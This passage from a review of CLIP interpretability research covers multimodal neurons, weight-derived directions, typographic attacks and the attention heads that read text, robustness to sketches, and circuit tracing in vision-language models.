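Showing only the top images can make a feature look purer or more versatile than it is. If each feature in the sparser model were active equally often, it would respond to about 375 of the 80,000 images, and a display of the top ten would show less than 3 per cent of those 375. The rest might be other animals, or things that resemble dogs. As with OpenAI's neurons, the display also leaves out the dog images that the feature misses. A fair count would start from labelled images of dogs in each style, and report how often the feature responds to them and how often it responds to something else.

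### Reading directions from the weights

One way to reduce the dependence on chosen images is to study the model's weights. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, analysed the last four layers of a large CLIP vision transformer. Each of these layers has 16 attention heads, units that gather information from the patches of a picture and add it to the vector for the whole image. A matrix $W$ determines what a head adds, and one can split it into simple parts:

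$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, the head reads the direction $u_i$ from its input and writes the direction $v_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. With 64 parts per head, the four layers have 4,096 output directions. Gentile and colleagues described each one as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few phrases, which they computed with CLIP's text encoder and corrected for the modality gap.

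Some of the directions describe appearance and others describe ideas. One in the last layer matches "pink red", "scarlet reds" and "red telephone". Another matches winter clothing and bare trees, and a third matches surf culture and San Diego. The most abstract combines "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have no outline or texture in common. If these examples are typical, the high layers add colour, number and subject to the same vector, without a single organising principle.

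The descriptions may make the directions look more coherent than they are. The procedure favours phrases similar to those already chosen, and a language model then rated how well the phrases fitted together, so the scores are partly a result of how the phrases were selected. Without that preference for similar phrases, the descriptions reproduced the directions more accurately but made less sense as a group. The researchers also found the images that best matched each direction in a collection of about 12 million, and had another model judge whether they fitted the description. They illustrate the matches with the top three images for each direction, an even smaller sample than the top ten of 80,000.

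## Whether concept features drive the model's answers

A feature can respond to dogs in every style without affecting the label the model gives a dog. To find out whether features like the Spider-Man neuron produce CLIP's answers, researchers have to change the picture or something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Written words that change the label

Goh and colleagues altered photographs of one thing by writing the name of another on them, which they call a typographic attack. In one example, the most probable class for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. After they printed "pizza" over the photograph in eight places, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7 per cent and that of "Chihuahua" was 1.5 per cent.

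They repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image features. An attack counted as successful if it changed the top answer to the intended class.

| Intended class | Text added | Pixels changed (per cent) | Successful attacks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6 | 95.4 |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3 | 62.2 |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4 | 46.5 |
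| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0 | 36.4 |

The text encoder played no part in these answers, so the attacks did not work by matching a written word to the same word in a class description. The classifier may have learned "trash" from photographs of labelled bins, but few photographs of Siamese cats contain the word "meow". That word probably activates some of the features the classifier uses to recognise the cat. The "meow" attack is better evidence for abstraction than a neuron's top images, because the shared features affect the label. But the researchers found it by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words, so it doesn't show how often words and things share features.

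OpenAI attributes the attacks to excessive abstraction. It argues that CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to both things and their symbols, so a written word can have the same effect as the thing it names.

The attacks could also work if separate parts of the network recognised words and objects, and the part for words had more influence on the answer. In that case, they would be weak evidence of how CLIP labels drawings, which usually contain no writing.

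### Where the model reads

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found support for both accounts. They matched ImageNet photographs to pictures of the written class names instead of text descriptions, so only the image encoder was involved. This gave the right class for 10.6 per cent of the photographs, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. The image encoder therefore connects some written words with what they mean.

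But CLIP can also read text that has no meaning. The researchers had it match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings in its text encoder, with 20,000 to choose from. It found the right string for 62 per cent of the pictures, compared with 76 per cent for real words.

They then looked for separate directions in the embedding by training one matrix to keep information about what a picture shows and discard information about spelling, and another to do the reverse. The first matrix reduced the embedding from 512 numbers to 256, and the second reduced it to 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

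| Test | Original embedding | Spelling discarded | Only spelling kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| The same with a written string added | 33.0 | 40.6 | 0.1 |
| Pictures of real words matched to text | 76.3 | 1.4 | 91.9 |
| Pictures of random strings matched to text | 61.9 | 0.1 | 88.2 |

The separation that Materzyńska and colleagues call clean is cleaner for spelling than for objects. The second matrix isolates spelling almost perfectly, but discarding the spelling lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by six points and recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the added writing. The final embedding also cannot show whether separate parts of the network processed the writing.

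In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes at every layer of five CLIP vision transformers, using photographs with misleading words on them. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, after a few attention heads that focused unusually strongly on the image patches containing text.

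Hufe and colleagues then changed how these heads divide their attention, giving a share $\alpha$ to the vector that represents the whole picture and $1-\alpha$ to the patches. As $\alpha$ rose, the written label became less probable and the correct one more probable. Switching off such heads, which made up at most about a tenth of all heads in any model, raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added words by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs changed by less than one point.

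Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the heads in another way and obtained larger gains. They trained a sparse dictionary of features for each head and measured how strongly written patches drove each feature. They also used the clarity score, reasoning that pictures with similar writing often have nothing else in common. Suppressing the heads with low clarity raised average accuracy on the photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point. When they suppressed a head only if its output was unusually large for the picture, the loss on ordinary photographs fell to about 0.2 points and accuracy under attack was 76.8 per cent.

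If the same components handled words and objects, switching them off should have harmed both, so these experiments favour a partly separate pathway for reading. The pathway may not be separate throughout, because the heads that read and the heads that recognise objects add to the same vector, and later layers could combine their outputs. The results also may not carry over to the ResNets that Goh and colleagues studied, which lack such heads in most layers. Still, a word can override an object even if the model has no single feature for both, so typographic attacks are weaker evidence for abstraction than OpenAI suggested.

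Testing the altered models on ImageNet-Sketch would be easy. The result would matter especially for the clarity method, because a feature that covers photographs, drawings and logos of dogs can also have low clarity. If suppressing the supposed reading heads lowered accuracy much more on sketches than on photographs, some of those heads would be doing something other than reading.

### What robust models have in common

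*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, comparing models that handle unusual images well with models that do not. It covers 39 models: sixteen CLIP models trained on web data, the same sixteen after fine-tuning on ImageNet, three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, and four classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet. On average across five shifted tests, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the web-trained models were the most robust, the fine-tuned ones came next, and the other seven had no effective robustness.

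In many of the web-trained models, a few numbers in the embedding were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features, and detect them with a measure called kurtosis:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $h_i$ is one of the $d$ numbers in an image's embedding, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. Kurtosis is about 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve. If one of 512 numbers was 20 and the rest came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, kurtosis would be about 99.

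None of the seven models without effective robustness had outlier features. But some robust models also lacked them, and most of the fine-tuned models kept considerable robustness after losing them. In this sample, outlier features therefore indicate robustness but are not required for it. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produces both the features and the robustness. They did not test whether removing the outlier features lowers accuracy on shifted images.

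They also counted the concepts each model encoded, using 63,305 pictures labelled with 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials. A direction in the embedding counted as encoding a concept if it separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it with an average precision of at least 0.9. Web-trained CLIP models encoded more concepts than their fine-tuned counterparts or the ImageNet classifiers. But so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, which were not robust. The third, which was also trained on Flickr tags, encoded barely more concepts than a ResNet-50 classifier.

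Encoding many concepts is therefore not enough to make a model robust. It does not seem strictly necessary either, because the fine-tuned models encoded fewer concepts and stayed fairly robust. Crabbé and colleagues attribute the number of concepts to the kind of text used in training. Together, these findings are some evidence against the idea that captions improve accuracy on sketches by giving models more concepts. However, the study counted concepts of every kind and did not check whether each one covered several styles.

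The directions were not neat units either. In most of the CLIP models, each direction encoded more than ten concepts on average.

Crabbé and colleagues also ranked directions by their importance to the classifier, multiplying the weight that the classifier gives a direction by how closely images align with it on average. In the two smaller OpenAI vision transformers, the top direction was best at detecting "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". These are textures, which neither the abstraction account nor the shape account predicts. However, a direction can rank highly because all the class vectors share it, and then it hardly affects the answer.

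### One set of features, two classifiers

The model's answer also depends on how a classifier weights the features. CLIP lost nearly all of its effective robustness when its developers replaced the text vectors with a classifier fitted to ImageNet photographs while keeping the same features.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature measures whether an animal looks like a dog or a cat, and another measures whether the background is typical of dog or cat photographs. In photographs, each feature has a mean of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. In sketches, which have no background, the second feature has a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A classifier fitted to photographs would weight the two features equally, while a text vector that described only the animal would give the second no weight.

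| Weights | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Animal and background equally | 92.1 | 76.0 |

The fitted classifier's higher accuracy on ImageNet explains only part of the lost robustness. CLIP's developers also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 photographs per class. The effective robustness of these classifiers was between that of the zero-shot model and that of the fully fitted one, and it declined as they trained on more photographs. With 16 photographs per class, the classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot model but less robust.

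Class vectors derived from text therefore account for some of the robustness, though on sketches they add only a few points to what the image features provide.

The wording of the text matters too. *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024) compared standard class descriptions with longer ones that mention the object's typical features, using 19,097 photographs of 15 ImageNet classes. Removing the object lowered the model's fit score for the longer descriptions by 55.6 per cent, but for the standard ones by only 1.9 per cent. The scores for the standard descriptions apparently also depend strongly on the surroundings, though the model could still rank the right class first with them.

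Unlike refitting the classifier, fine-tuning changes the features. Crabbé and colleagues found that OpenAI's zero-shot models encoded between 77 and 105 concepts that neither their fine-tuned versions nor ImageNet classifiers of the same design encoded. When they blended the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version, kurtosis and effective robustness declined together. The most important directions also changed, from general textures to specific scenes such as a tennis court or a flight of stairs. Fine-tuning on photographs thus seems to narrow what the features represent, but it is unknown which of these changes reduces accuracy on sketches.

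### Switching off parts of CLIP

Researchers have also intervened directly on CLIP's components. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) divides the embedding into the contributions of individual attention heads. This analysis helped reduce the model's reliance on misleading cues. But not every head had a clear role, and the method covered only the heads' direct contributions to the embedding, not their effects on later layers.

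Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced part of this missing influence, from each neuron through the later heads to the embedding. For any one neuron, the effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images. Many neurons affected several unrelated subjects, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these combinations to generate pictures that the model misclassified, by including things that its neurons associate with a wrong class. This is good evidence that neurons influence the model's answers, but the neurons involved combine several concepts rather than cleanly detecting one.

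The ResNets in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons end with an attention layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) shows that a neuron's contribution to the embedding depends on which head of that layer it passes through. A single direction describes a neuron's contribution through one head fairly well, but the neuron's total contribution much less well. So even a neuron with consistent top images, such as the Spider-Man neuron, may affect the embedding in several ways.

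Concepts in the embedding affect some of the model's answers. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), removing the most influential concept from a CLIP ResNet's representation of a photograph changed the predicted class 5.9 per cent of the time, and removing the top ten changed it 16.9 per cent of the time. Most predictions stayed the same even then. The remaining features may have been enough to identify the object, or the learned concepts may have captured only part of what the model uses.

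*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes edits that remove concepts from images, such as replacing the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. After such edits, 96 per cent of the pictures kept their original label, and the embeddings still contained the removed concepts. The encoder seems to infer them from the rest of the scene. A drawing of a ship without any sea could likewise activate a sea feature, so we cannot tell what a model uses for sketches from what the sketches leave out.

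Some components that influence the model's answers make them worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off the 144 attention heads in a small CLIP vision transformer one at a time, and removing a single head could raise average recall in image search by up to 1.2 per cent. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features for blondeness, for land and water backgrounds and for written text, all of which can mislead a classifier.

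### Circuits in models that answer in words

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied ten large vision-language models, which attach a language model to an image encoder. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, they asked each model to name the main object in a picture, to find out which attention heads in the language model carry information from the image to the answer.

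Switching off one head at a time revealed little. In one model, for 80 per cent of the pictures, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect on the answer's score. The researchers therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

The list $x$ has a 1 for each head left on and a 0 for each head switched off, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the correct word, and $\theta$ gives each head's contribution. In every model, the formula explained over 77 per cent of the variance on average. It took far more heads to destroy an answer than to produce one, which suggests that many heads duplicate one another.

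The models used similar heads for objects with similar meanings, and Kim and colleagues conclude that meaning, rather than appearance, determines which heads matter. They found similar patterns with 300 of DomainNet's photographs, sketches and clip-art images. This is some of the most direct causal evidence that a model processes an object the same way across styles. But these heads come after the image encoder, which may already have converted a sketch into a form the language model can use. The result does not show how the encoder would do that, or whether it uses the same features for sketches and photographs.

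In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced the computation in more detail in Google's Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters. In each of the language model's 34 layers, they replaced one block with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the block's output from a few active features. They then estimated how strongly each feature influenced later ones by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the later feature changes with it. Human experts grouped the strongest links into circuits, such as one that connects a picture of Mars with space shuttles.

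Features that combined visual and semantic information appeared only in the higher layers, roughly as OpenAI's account of CLIP would suggest. Yet visually similar features also tended to cluster and become active together, so the language model organised features by appearance as well as by meaning. To test the circuits, Yang and colleagues strengthened or weakened features, or moved parts of one circuit into another, and checked whether the output changed as expected. They judged the changes by inspection and used the version of the model that contained the transcoders. The tests therefore show that the features can steer answers, but not how often the original model relies on them. The tracing also starts from the image encoder's output, so it does not explain how the encoder turns a drawing into features.

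### Removing what photographs and sketches share

No study appears to have identified the features that an image-text model shares between photographs and drawings of the same objects, removed them, and measured how much worse the model then recognises sketches. Kempf and colleagues compared the circuits for different styles but did not disable the shared neurons to measure the effect on accuracy.

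*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) fitted classifiers to sparse features of ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. It reports that the features carry over to these images, which makes them plausible candidates for a removal experiment, but it did not remove any. The model was DINOv2, which learned without captions, so even a successful removal experiment on it could not show that captions produced the shared features.

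Wang and Kang (2024) report the nearest intervention on CLIP in *Attention Head Purification*. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in several styles, they dropped the attention heads that seemed least useful across styles, and with a suitable choice of heads, accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose. The discarded heads mostly attended to backgrounds, while the most useful head attended to the object. They then developed a training method that learns a weight for each head, favouring heads whose features have similar distributions across styles.

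Their result shows that some of CLIP's components interfere with recognition when the style changes. It does not show that the remaining components work by recognising the subject, because a head that responds to outlines would also be useful across styles.
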